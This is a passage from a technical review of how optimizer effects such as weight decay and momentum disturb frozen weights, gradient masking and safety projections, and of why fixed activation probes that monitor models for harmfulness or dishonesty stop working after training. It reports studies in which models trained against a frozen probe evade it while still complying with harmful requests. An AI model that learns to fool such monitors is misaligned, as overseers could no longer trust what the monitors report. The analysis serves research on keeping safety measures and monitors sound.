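| Run | Steps | Accumulated learning rate | Share of a frozen weight that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnani.AI's last supervised stage, peak 0.0000005 | 2,400 | 0.0008 | 99.99% |
| Short fine-tune, peak 0.00001, linear to zero | 1,000 | 0.005 | 99.95% |
| Gnani.AI's vocabulary training, as assumed above | 8,000 | 0.4 | 96.1% |
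| Long pretraining run, peak 0.0003, cosine to zero | 500,000 | 75 | 0.06% |

A developer who tests a freezing method on short fine-tunes would probably never notice that weight decay is shrinking the frozen weights. In a long pretraining run, the same code would shrink them almost to zero. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a frozen weight falls to half its original value once the accumulated learning rate reaches 6.9, which takes about 23,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003.

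With Adam, the older form of weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss, shrinks frozen weights much faster. The penalty supplies a frozen weight's only gradient, $\lambda\theta$, and Adam's rescaling cancels $\lambda$, so the weight moves towards zero by roughly the full learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight of 0.02 reaches zero in about 200 steps. In PyTorch, Adam uses this older form by default and AdamW uses the newer one.

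### Other ways a frozen weight can move

Weight decay is one of several things that can change frozen weights. The others in this section follow from the update rules and from how the software works, and it is unclear how often they have harmed a real training run.

When developers freeze a weight partway through a run, AdamW's *momentum*, its running average of past gradients, keeps moving the weight for a while. With common settings of 0.9 for that average and 0.95 for the average of squared gradients, a weight that had been moving steadily travels about 12 times its last step before the freeze. If that step was 0.0001, the weight moves another 0.0012, which is 6% of a weight of 0.02. Most gradients are noisy, so the extra movement is usually much smaller. Unlike the movement from weight decay, it stops by itself. It also doesn't occur when the weight is frozen from the start with a fresh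 optimizer, as long as its gradient is always zero.

The momentum leak can last longer with Muon, an optimizer that *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) describes as increasingly common since 2025. Muon keeps a running sum of past gradients for each weight matrix, then rescales this sum so that the update has a fixed size. If the gradient of the whole matrix drops to zero, the sum shrinks at each step but keeps its direction, so the rescaled update is as large as before. Implementations typically add a tiny constant during the rescaling, so the updates fade once the sum becomes comparably small. With a momentum setting of 0.95 and a constant of $10^{-7}$, a sum that starts at size 1 takes about 300 steps to become that small, and the matrix moves by nearly the full amount at each step.

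PyTorch also treats a gradient of zero differently from a missing gradient. The optimizer skips a weight whose gradient is missing, but still applies decay and momentum to one whose gradient is zero. Since version 2.0, PyTorch's standard command for clearing gradients between steps removes them by default, whereas earlier versions set them to zero. A script that freezes a layer mid-run can therefore leave the layer unchanged in newer versions but let it decay in older ones. Removing the gradient can't protect individual rows of a weight matrix, because the gradient is either present or missing for the whole matrix.

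*Batch normalization* layers, which are common in image models, contain values that change without the optimizer. These are running averages of the mean and variance of the layer's inputs, and they update whenever the model processes a batch in training mode, even if all its weights are frozen. With PyTorch's default setting, 22 batches replace about 90% of the old average. Most language models use normalization that keeps no such averages, so this mainly affects models with an image component.

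*Tied weights* cause a different problem. Many language models use one matrix for both the input and output rows, so training the input rows also changes the output rows. PyTorch normally lists a shared matrix under only one name, so a rule that freezes everything named after the output layer may match nothing and produce no error. Gnani.AI's model has separate matrices, and Raj and colleagues reject tied weights as an explanation for their results.

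Restoring the frozen weights from a saved copy after each step undoes every change the optimizer makes to them, while setting the decay coefficient to zero prevents only the changes from weight decay. At Gnani.AI, the copy holds about 705 million numbers, or 2.8 gigabytes at full precision, a small amount for a model with 32 billion parameters. Batch normalization averages need a separate copy.

The program also has to restore and compare the right version of the weights. Many training programs keep a full-precision copy, which the optimizer updates, and a rounded 16-bit copy, which the model computes with. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, decay shrinks a weight by 0.001% per step. In the common BF16 format, the rounded copy doesn't change until the weight has shrunk by 0.2% to 0.4%. A bit-for-bit comparison of the rounded copies could therefore pass for the first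 200 steps while the full-precision weights are shrinking.

### A parameter with the wrong decay setting

A mistake can be just as hard to see when parameters are meant to train without weight decay. *PolyGLU* (Medeiros, 2026) describes a 597-million-parameter language model in which each neuron selects among four activation functions, which turn a neuron's input into its output. Four learned numbers per neuron represent its default tendency to select each function. These numbers start at zero, and Medeiros intended to exempt them from decay.

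The training code applied weight decay to every parameter stored as a two-dimensional table, a rule that usually selects the weight matrices. Each layer's preferences were stored as a 4,096-by-4 table, so the code also decayed them, with a coefficient of 0.1, for about the first 10,000 of 19,531 steps. Medeiros then corrected the setting and carried over the optimizer's running averages. The loss curve has no visible jump at that point.

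Medeiros says that weight decay suppressed the preferences and left them almost uniform at the end of training. The shrinkage formula makes this doubtful. The peak learning rate was 0.0001, and the accumulated learning rate was only about 0.78 when the error was fixed, so decay could have removed at most 7.5% of a preference that existed from the start, and less of one that grew during training.

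The low learning rate is a more likely explanation. AdamW usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, and the learning rates over the whole run added up to only about 1. A preference could get near 1 only if nearly every step pushed it in the same direction. The preferences also stayed almost uniform through the last 9,500 steps, when no decay acted on them. The model still made decisive choices because a separate small network selected activation functions based on the input. A second run without the error would settle the question, but Medeiros had the budget for only one pretraining run.

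### Weight sizes under a falling learning rate

Weight decay also changes the size of weights that are training normally, which can affect a frozen part of the model indirectly. Apte measured the average weight size in a 932-million-parameter model trained with Muon. The decay coefficient stayed at 0.1 while the learning rate fell from 0.0048 to 0.00048. The average peaked early and then fell steadily for the rest of the run.

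The balance between gradient steps and decay that Kosson and colleagues describe explains this. Let $W$ be a weight matrix and suppose each update has size $u$ and is roughly perpendicular to $W$. Then one step changes the squared size to about

$$\|W\|^2(1-2\eta\lambda)+\eta^2u^2,$$

and the size stops changing when

$$\|W\|^2=\frac{\eta\,u^2}{2\lambda}.$$

When the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, this balanced size falls to about 32% ($\sqrt{0.1}$) of its earlier value. The weights need roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to approach it, which is about 2,000 steps at Apte's peak rate and 21,000 at the final rate. In an AdamW run with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, they would need about 33,000 steps at the peak and 330,000 at a tenth of it, so the weights might still be shrinking when training ends.

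Apte's remedy is to lower the decay coefficient with the learning rate so that $\eta/\lambda$ stays constant. In the experiment, the weights settled at a roughly constant size, and the model reached the ordinary run's best validation loss in 30% fewer steps. But a frozen weight would still shrink, only more slowly. In the example of a 500,000-step pretraining run, 0.4% of the weight would remain instead of 0.06%.

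Even a perfectly frozen block may gain influence if the surrounding weights shrink to a third of their size. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer usually rescales that total, so the relative size of the contributions matters. The trained layers can adapt to this, and Apte didn't test models with frozen blocks, so the effect is only a possibility inferred from the architecture.

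### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

Several alignment methods depend on controlling which weights a training example can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed training a model so that it learns an unwanted capability mainly in a chosen part of the network, which developers then delete. During training, a mask blocks or reweights gradients depending on the example.

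One test routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small set of neurons in the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Those neurons were deleted, and the model was briefly retrained on ordinary web text, then trained on two virology documents to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss on related biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text.

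Cloud and colleagues write that any gradient-based optimizer can use the modified gradients. Their language model experiments include runs with Adam and AdamW at a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The method is not always meant to hold weights still. In an experiment on children's stories, the most strongly routed tokens had a mask value of −0.75 outside the chosen neurons, which reversed the direction of their gradients for the other weights in the affected layers.

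*Selective gradient masking* is a stricter version of the method. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) divide the model's weights into removable and general ones. When an example is labeled as covering the unwanted subject, they set the gradients of the general weights to zero just before the optimizer step. They use AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.1 but don't discuss what momentum or decay does to the masked weights.

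A masked weight can still move a lot. With the paper's settings, a weight whose gradient is masked for a single step moves about 92% as far as it did on the previous step, because of momentum. If a general weight had been masked throughout the largest run, which had 254 million parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.006, weight decay would have shrunk it to about 5% of its initial value, assuming the learning rate followed a cosine schedule to zero.

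But this movement probably doesn't break the guarantee, because the method only requires that the general weights learn nothing from the labelled examples. On a masked step, momentum comes from earlier, unmasked examples and decay depends only on the weight's current value, so neither contains information about the masked text. The zeroed gradients do lower the optimizer's running averages, which slightly changes the size of later steps. The general weights also keep training on everything else. In the largest run, the labelled subject, biology, made up only 3.7% of the tokens.

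The published tests also make a large leak unlikely in these small models. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That figure includes any knowledge that reached the general weights through the optimizer.

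In the biology experiment, the model needed 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model that had learned it normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method. These tests measure what the finished model has learned, so they cover leaks that nobody thought to look for.

The removable weights might be more exposed to decay because the program switches them off on text labelled as general. They then get no gradient, but decay still shrinks them. This could matter because developers may want to keep a version of the model that includes these weights, for example for trusted medical researchers. Before the deletion, the default biology model was only as good at biology as a normal model trained with 85% less compute. Looser masks reduced this penalty to 30%, which suggests that the masks caused much of it. Shilov and colleagues didn't test whether decay contributed.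 They could test this by exempting the removable weights from decay on steps when they get no gradient.

### Freezing safety-critical weights

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for refusing harmful requests and freeze them during later training. This requires their values to stay exactly the same, so it is more vulnerable to weight decay than gradient routing is. If the important weights are scattered across many matrices, developers can't exclude whole matrices from the optimizer without freezing much of the model, so they have to zero individual gradients, as engineers at Gnani.AI did.

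In an ordinary fine-tune of about 1,000 steps, decay would barely change the frozen weights. Continued pretraining can run much longer, so it is riskier even at a low learning rate. Gnani.AI's main continued-pretraining stage lasted about 58,000 steps with a peak rate of 0.00001. At a decay coefficient of 0.1, a frozen weight would shrink by about 5% over that stage. It is unknown whether this would weaken refusals, and the effect could be small if all the weights in a layer shrink together.

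Leaving the weights unfrozen doesn't protect them either if the new training data rarely involves refusals. Apte analyses a simple case in which one weight $w$ has the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$. The best value is $c$, and $a$ measures how much the loss depends on the weight. With plain gradient descent and constant weight decay, the weight eventually settles at

$$\frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,c .$$

With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight with $a=1$ keeps 91% of its best value, while one with $a=0.001$ keeps only 1%. A weight that matters only for rare prompts has a small $a$ on average, so decay can gradually remove its effect on those prompts while barely changing the training loss. This takes a long training run, and AdamW's rescaling changes the numbers.

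Freezing weights exactly may still not preserve the model's behaviour. In Gnani.AI's run without English text, the old rows apparently stayed fixed, yet the model's English score was 29 points below the original because the new rows had changed. A model could likewise refuse less often even with every safety-critical weight unchanged, because other layers now send those weights different inputs or outweigh their output. Raj and colleagues tested for changes in both the weights and the behaviour, by comparing the frozen rows bit for bit and running HellaSwag. For safety-critical weights, the equivalent of running HellaSwag would be to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

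## A fixed probe reading a model that keeps changing

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to detect a property such as dishonesty. Even if a probe passes a bit-for-bit comparison like the one at Gnani.AI throughout a training run, it can stop working because the model that produces its inputs keeps changing.

### How a linear probe works

An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for a token. To fit a linear probe, a developer runs a few hundred labelled texts through the model, records the activations at one layer and trains a simple classifier on them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, rescales each number by its usual spread and fits a logistic regression. The result is a weight vector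 $w$ and an offset $b$, and the score for a new activation $x$ is

$$z(x) = w\cdot x + b .$$

A score above zero counts as, say, harmful. The score depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$, so changes perpendicular to $w$ don't affect it. The probe's measured accuracy therefore holds only if the activations keep the same distribution along $w$ as when the developer fitted the probe.

The usual measure of a probe is its *AUC*, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose harmful texts score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.998, and a threshold of zero classifies 98% of texts correctly. If further training lowers every score by 3, the AUC stays at 0.998, but the probe flags only 16% of harmful texts at the same threshold.

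Rotation damages the ranking itself. If the direction that separates the two classes turns by an angle $\theta$, and each class spreads equally in every direction, the separation along the probe's direction is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. In the example, the AUC would be 0.993 after a turn of 30°, 0.92 after 60° and 0.5 after 90°.

Weight decay could also break the precondition. Probes usually read the running total of layer outputs before it is rescaled, so if decay shrinks that total by 20%, the probe's score changes even though rescaling keeps the next layer's input the same. With an offset of −10, the score for a harmful text with $w\cdot x=12$ would fall from 2 to −0.4. This follows from the architecture, but how much it matters in real runs is unknown.

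### Probes under continued training

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how quickly a fixed probe fails. Most of the study uses small transformers, with eight layers and 256 numbers per activation, trained from scratch on 120,000 synthetic stories. Each story fills the slots of a template, so the correct name, place and object are known. Probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, for all three random seeds.

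The information was still there. Dingeto ran about 7,000 unlabelled examples through the old and new models and fitted an *affine map*, a matrix $A$ and a shift $c$ that turn each new activation into an estimate of the old one. Feeding the mapped activations to the old probe restored its full performance in all nine cases, which included pairs of models trained separately from different seeds. For a linear probe,

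$$w\cdot(Ax+c)+b = (A^{\top}w)\cdot x + (w\cdot c+b),$$

so this *realignment* amounts to replacing the probe with a new one, without using any new labels.

Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that could also stretch and squeeze the activations along 16 to 64 directions. These results come from three pairs of models, only one of which compares a model with its own later checkpoint.

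Fitting a fresh probe shows whether information has moved or been lost. In another of Dingeto's experiments, an extra training objective pulled the activations towards a reconstruction made from a text description of them. The model predicted text as well as before, but even fresh probes lost accuracy at every strength of the objective, a loss that no realignment can repair.

Ordinary training can also cause such a loss. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small public language model, with extra outputs that kept 64 common words easy to read from its activations. Dingeto then removed those outputs, continued with plain language modelling, and fitted new probes along the way. The probes' AUC fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and to 0.79–0.81 after 2,000, close to the AUC for a model that never had the extra outputs. Applying the extra outputs' training loss at every tenth step kept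 the AUC at 0.85–0.90.

A low learning rate should make probes last longer, although these experiments didn't test this. On the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash schedule, for example, only 1.4% of the run's accumulated learning rate would remain after a probe was fitted at 40 trillion tokens. Dingeto's 1,500 steps are therefore a poor guide to how long a probe lasts in a large model near the end of training.

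### Routine updates to larger models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested fixed probes on language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters after routine updates. These updates included *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower precision, *LoRA*, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, and *QLoRA*, which does the same on top of a quantized model. Each test combined a model, a property, an update, a layer and one of five fitted probes.

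| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

In a smaller set of tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly moved. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or reached a final AUC above 0.70. That test is lenient, but typical recovery for the privacy and harmfulness probes was above 90%.

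A small fall in AUC can mean that a probe misses many more harmful prompts. For harmfulness probes, the median AUC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Monitors that check millions of ordinary conversations need low false alarm rates like this one.

Tsatsos found much less damage after a heavier update. In four model families, probes for harmful requests worked about as well after DeepSeek fine-tuned the models on 800,000 samples, many of them long reasoning traces. The probes also kept working on the developers' own chat models. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept more of the separation than expected from the angles, perhaps because part of the turn was perpendicular to $w$.

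The property each probe detects may explain much of the difference between the studies. Tsatsos used the XSTest prompts, and so did Duan for one of four properties. Duan's probes for that property had large drops in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. Duan suggests that narrow features like personal information lie along directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning displaces them easily. Dingeto's probes, which failed quickly, also detected narrow facts, such as a character's name. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible pattern.

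A probe can also keep a good AUC after its threshold has become useless. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples each, after which the models almost never refused harmful requests. Probes fitted before the fine-tuning still ranked prompts with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.995, but at their original thresholds they were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, on a set where calling every prompt harmful would be 67% accurate.

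Even a working probe may be weak evidence of a model's safety. Lee and colleagues found that models without any safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as safety-trained versions did. A probe for this distinction shows that the model represents a request as harmful, but not that the model will refuse it.

### Training a model against its own probe

In these experiments, the probe only watched the model. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen instead used probes as the training signal in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The model generates responses, the probe scores each token, and training lowers

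$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\max\big(0,\,1+z(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of response tokens and $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The first term is a *hinge loss*. A token with a score of 2 costs 3, a token at the threshold costs 1, and a token at −1 or below costs nothing and contributes no gradient. The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original's. It doesn't cover harmful requests, where the researchers wanted the behaviour to change.

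For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been removed. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from the BeaverTails dataset. For honesty, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B with examples from Liars' Bench, in which models are told to deceive. The runs lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

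The experiment compared a frozen probe with one that continued training after every model update and one that was refitted from scratch each time. The table gives results for a single linear probe. StrongREJECT scores a response from 0 to 1 by how useful it is to someone with a harmful request.

| Probe during training | StrongREJECT score | AUC of a fresh probe afterwards (Mistral, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
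| No training | – | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Frozen | Stayed above 0.40 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Fell substantially | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | Similar to continuous updates | 0.88, 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the hinge loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests, so the loss did not reveal the failure. The scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together until the average harmful response was below the threshold, as in the earlier example of a uniform shift. On Llama, this was visible within the first five steps. Once every token had passed the margin, the hinge loss gave no further gradient, although the model had not learned the intended behaviour.

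The accumulated learning rate in these runs was at most 0.0025, half that of the short fine-tune in the table of shrinking weights. The comparison is rough because LoRA adds its own matrices, but it suggests that a little training can defeat a probe when the loss pushes directly along the direction the probe reads.

The updated and refitted probes turned up to about 90° from their starting direction. Part of this angle may come from the fitting, since many weight vectors can separate the same activations almost equally well. But the fresh probes' AUC shows that the two classes remained separable, even in the models that had evaded a frozen probe.

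Honesty also improved on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a continuously updated linear probe, and to 0.70 or 0.75 with groups of probes, depending on the type of probe. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise.

The harmfulness results are less clear-cut. At the selected checkpoints, the models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted requests as harmless, for example by treating a "bomb" as a kind of dish. Many responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A probe penalizes harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good response looks like.

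The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because it may teach models to evade the tools that people need for oversight. The results with frozen probes support this concern. The results with updated probes are evidence against a blanket ban, but they come only from short runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers leave open whether the method still works under stronger optimization.

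### Limiting how far activations move

If drift makes probes fail, developers might try to limit it. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a limit preserves safety. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 harmful examples while penalizing the distance between its activations and those of the original safe model at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed near 35, but the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%. Training on a harmless task without the penalty moved the activations further. An alarm based on distance could therefore flag the harmless run but not the harmful one.

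The distance between the weights was no better a guide. In a similar experiment, it fell from 0.90 at step 60 to 0.88 at step 600, while the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%.

The direction in which activations move matters more to a probe than the distance. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a movement of length 35 in a random direction typically has a component of about 0.5 along any given probe's direction, compared with 35 for a movement straight along it. Angles between models can also be misleading, since Tsatsos found no clear relation between rotation and the change in AUC. Movement along the probe's direction $w$ is more informative. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the further a probe's average score moved, the lower its accuracy at the old threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

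Limiting changes in a model's internal states can still protect its behaviour if the limit is at the right layer. Lu and colleagues penalized changes in the model's last internal state before it chooses a token, using eight harmful prompts as anchors. This reduced harmful responses from 71% to 6%, averaged over four fine-tuning tasks. When they applied the same penalty at an intermediate layer on one of the tasks, harmful responses stayed above 50%, because later layers could undo its effect. A limit at the last layer helps preserve refusals, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe in the middle of the model keeps working.

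### The cost of refitting and what it assumes

Refitting a probe takes little compute compared with training a language model, but the total becomes significant if it is done after every training step. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, each update of a single probe took 2,000 small optimization steps. Getting current activations for all 1,500 labelled responses requires running them through the model again, while the model generates only 16 responses per training step, although it reads existing text much faster than it generates new text. If a probe only monitors the model, refitting can wait until the next checkpoint that someone plans to use.

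Realignment reduces the need for labels but requires a copy of the old model, or its stored activations on the same texts. It also works only if the map holds for texts outside the set used to fit it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that when researchers moved probes between different model families, flexible maps matched the fitting texts better than pure rotations, but the probes worked worse. Dingeto found that flexible maps did better, but tested them on synthetic stories that all followed the same few templates. A close fit doesn't guarantee that the probe will work, so some labelled examples are still needed to check it.

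*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids refitting the probe by describing each text by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred anchor texts. These angles stay the same if all activations rotate together or scale by the same factor, but change if the activations shift or stretch unevenly. Probes on the angles held up better after model updates than ordinary probes. However, they sometimes failed when transferred between different models, even when a probe fitted to the new model worked well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

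Refitting with labels also requires that the labelled examples still represent what the monitor will encounter. This requirement can fail even when the model doesn't change. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous.

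In the honesty experiment, new probes fitted and tested on Liars' Bench after training reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. On MASK, where the pressure to lie takes other forms, they reached only 0.69 to 0.72, and a probe on the original model did little better at 0.73. The near-perfect score on Liars' Bench is therefore weak evidence that a refitted probe would detect other kinds of lies.

Labels can also go out of date as the model changes. A request for a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it, but a statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, and training can change those beliefs. The researchers refitted their harmfulness probes on the same BeaverTails responses throughout, while the models' own responses turned into recipes and broken text. A team has to label some of the current model's recent responses to find out whether a refitted probe still works on it.

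## Fine-tuning that starts out orthogonal to safety-critical directions

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models on up to five harmless subjects, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less than before. Maths training lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 percentage points, but code training lowered one small Llama model's rate by 64.5 points.

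Some defences try to prevent this by controlling the direction in which the weights move. Developers look for the safety-critical directions, the few directions in weight space along which small changes damage safe behaviour most. They then keep the fine-tuning updates *orthogonal* to these directions, so that no update has a component along them. A direction can combine millions of weights, so this is more flexible than freezing individual safety-critical weights. The method is meant to guarantee that the model learns its new task and keeps its refusals, but it requires that the weights never move along the safety-critical directions.

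The lost refusals suggest that real fine-tuning updates are far from random. In a model with billions of weights, a random update would usually be almost orthogonal to a small set of safety-critical directions. On average, a set of $d$ directions among $n$ weights would contain only $d/n$ of the update's squared length, which is one part in 3 million for 1,000 directions and 3 billion weights.

### How projection defences work

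The simplest version edits the gradient. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, collect the safety-critical directions as the columns of a matrix $V$ and replace the task gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g .$$

If the only protected direction is $(0,1)$, a gradient of $(3,2)$ becomes $(3,0)$.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, build the projection into the model instead. Their method, GuardSpace, does the following for each weight matrix $W$:

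1. Run 520 harmful prompts through the safe model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$. Compute $C = XX^{\top}$, which shows how strongly these inputs use each direction.
2. Split the product $WC$ into components ranked by size. The largest contribute most to the layer's output on harmful prompts. Undo the multiplication by $C$ and turn the 128 smallest components into two small trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$.
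3. Using another 520 harmful prompts, find the *null space*, the directions in which $C$ is zero. Build a matrix $P$ that keeps these directions and removes all others, so that $PX=0$.
4. Freeze $W' = W - BAP$, so that adding $BAP$ back gives the original layer.
5. Train only $A$ and $B$, with the layer computing $(W'+BAP)x$ for an input $x$.

Because $PX=0$, the layer's output on the prompts in $X$ stays the same whatever values $A$ and $B$ take. Momentum and weight decay only change $A$ and $B$, so they can't change this output. Each later layer therefore receives the same inputs as before, so a projector fixed at the start stays valid for those prompts throughout the run.

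This exact result holds only for the prompts used to build $P$, and only for the first token of the response, because later response tokens are new inputs. The null space may also contain only the zero vector. Most of Llama-2-7B's layers take inputs of 4,096 numbers, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each supply more than 4,096 input vectors. If those vectors span the whole space, an implementation has to treat small values in $C$ as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

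GuardSpace still worked well in its developers' tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The share of harmful responses rose from 2.4% to 56% with ordinary LoRA, but only to 3.6% with GuardSpace. Removing GuardSpace's projector raised the share to 52% and barely changed maths accuracy, which was 28.6% without the projector and 28.0% with it. With a projector built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of responses were harmful. In a test over eight passes through the training data, attacks rarely succeeded with the fixed projector, whereas without it their success rate rose above 20% after six or seven passes.

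### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that starting out orthogonal isn't enough, because the fine-tuning loss can bend the path of the weights towards the safety-critical directions. They measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. If the original model is already ideal, the loss of safety equals the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one on safety prompts. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, this safety loss is about

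$$S \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

$F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the model's responses change along the corresponding direction. The $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues form the *sensitive subspace*.

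The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts. Here $g$ is the gradient at the start of fine-tuning, and $P$ now stands for projection onto the sensitive subspace.

1. *Low-rank sensitivity*: the top $d$ eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. *Initial orthogonality*: the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
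3. *Curvature coupling*: moving along the gradient turns it towards the sensitive subspace, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\|\ge\gamma$, where $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

Springer and colleagues analyse *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

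The first term barely enters the sensitive subspace, but the second does, so the drift into it grows as $t^2$. Safety loss grows as the square of that drift, which gives a fourth-power law:

$$S \approx \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

The paper's main statement of the law has an extra factor of $\lambda$, but the proof omits it and $\gamma$ already includes the curvature.

### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x+xy$. Only $y$ matters for safety, with a curvature of 10, so the safety loss is $5y^2$. At the origin the gradient is $(-1,0)$, which has no component along $y$. But the slope along $y$ equals $x$, so as soon as $x$ increases, training starts to push $y$ down. Early on,

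$$x\approx t,\qquad y\approx-\frac{t^2}{2}.$$

The safety loss is about 0.002 at $t=0.2$ and 0.032 at $t=0.4$. With plain gradient descent, $t$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so doubling that sum multiplies the early safety loss by 16.

If the law holds throughout a run, the schedule affects how much of the final safety loss a test halfway through would detect. At a constant learning rate, only a sixteenth of it has occurred by then. With linear decay to zero, the first half of the steps supplies three quarters of the accumulated learning rate and about 32% of the safety loss. The fine-tuning loss falls steadily in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the decline in safety.

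In practice the starting gradient is never exactly orthogonal. If its slope along $y$ were 0.05, then $y$ would be about $-0.05t-t^2/2$. The initial slope would contribute more to this movement than curvature until $t=0.1$. Well before then, doubling $t$ would multiply the safety loss by only about four.

### Projecting at every step

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space defences give only temporary protection unless developers keep updating the projection. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers fine-tuning without any projection. In the two-weight example, a defence that removes the $y$ component at every step keeps $y$ at zero for the whole run.

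A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive direction turns as the weights move. Suppose safety is perfect along the curve $y=x^2/2$ instead of the line $y=0$, so the safety loss is $5(y-x^2/2)^2$. The sensitive direction at the origin is still $y$, so a projection fixed there holds $y$ at zero while $x=t$ grows, and the curve bends away from the weights. The safety loss is then $1.25t^4$, which is the same fourth-power growth but has a different cause. If the program keeps re-estimating the direction, the weights follow the curve.

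The table shows the safety loss at $t=0.4$ for three shapes of the safe region, with the same fine-tuning loss each time.

| Where safety is perfect | No projection | Projection fixed at the start | Projection updated continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
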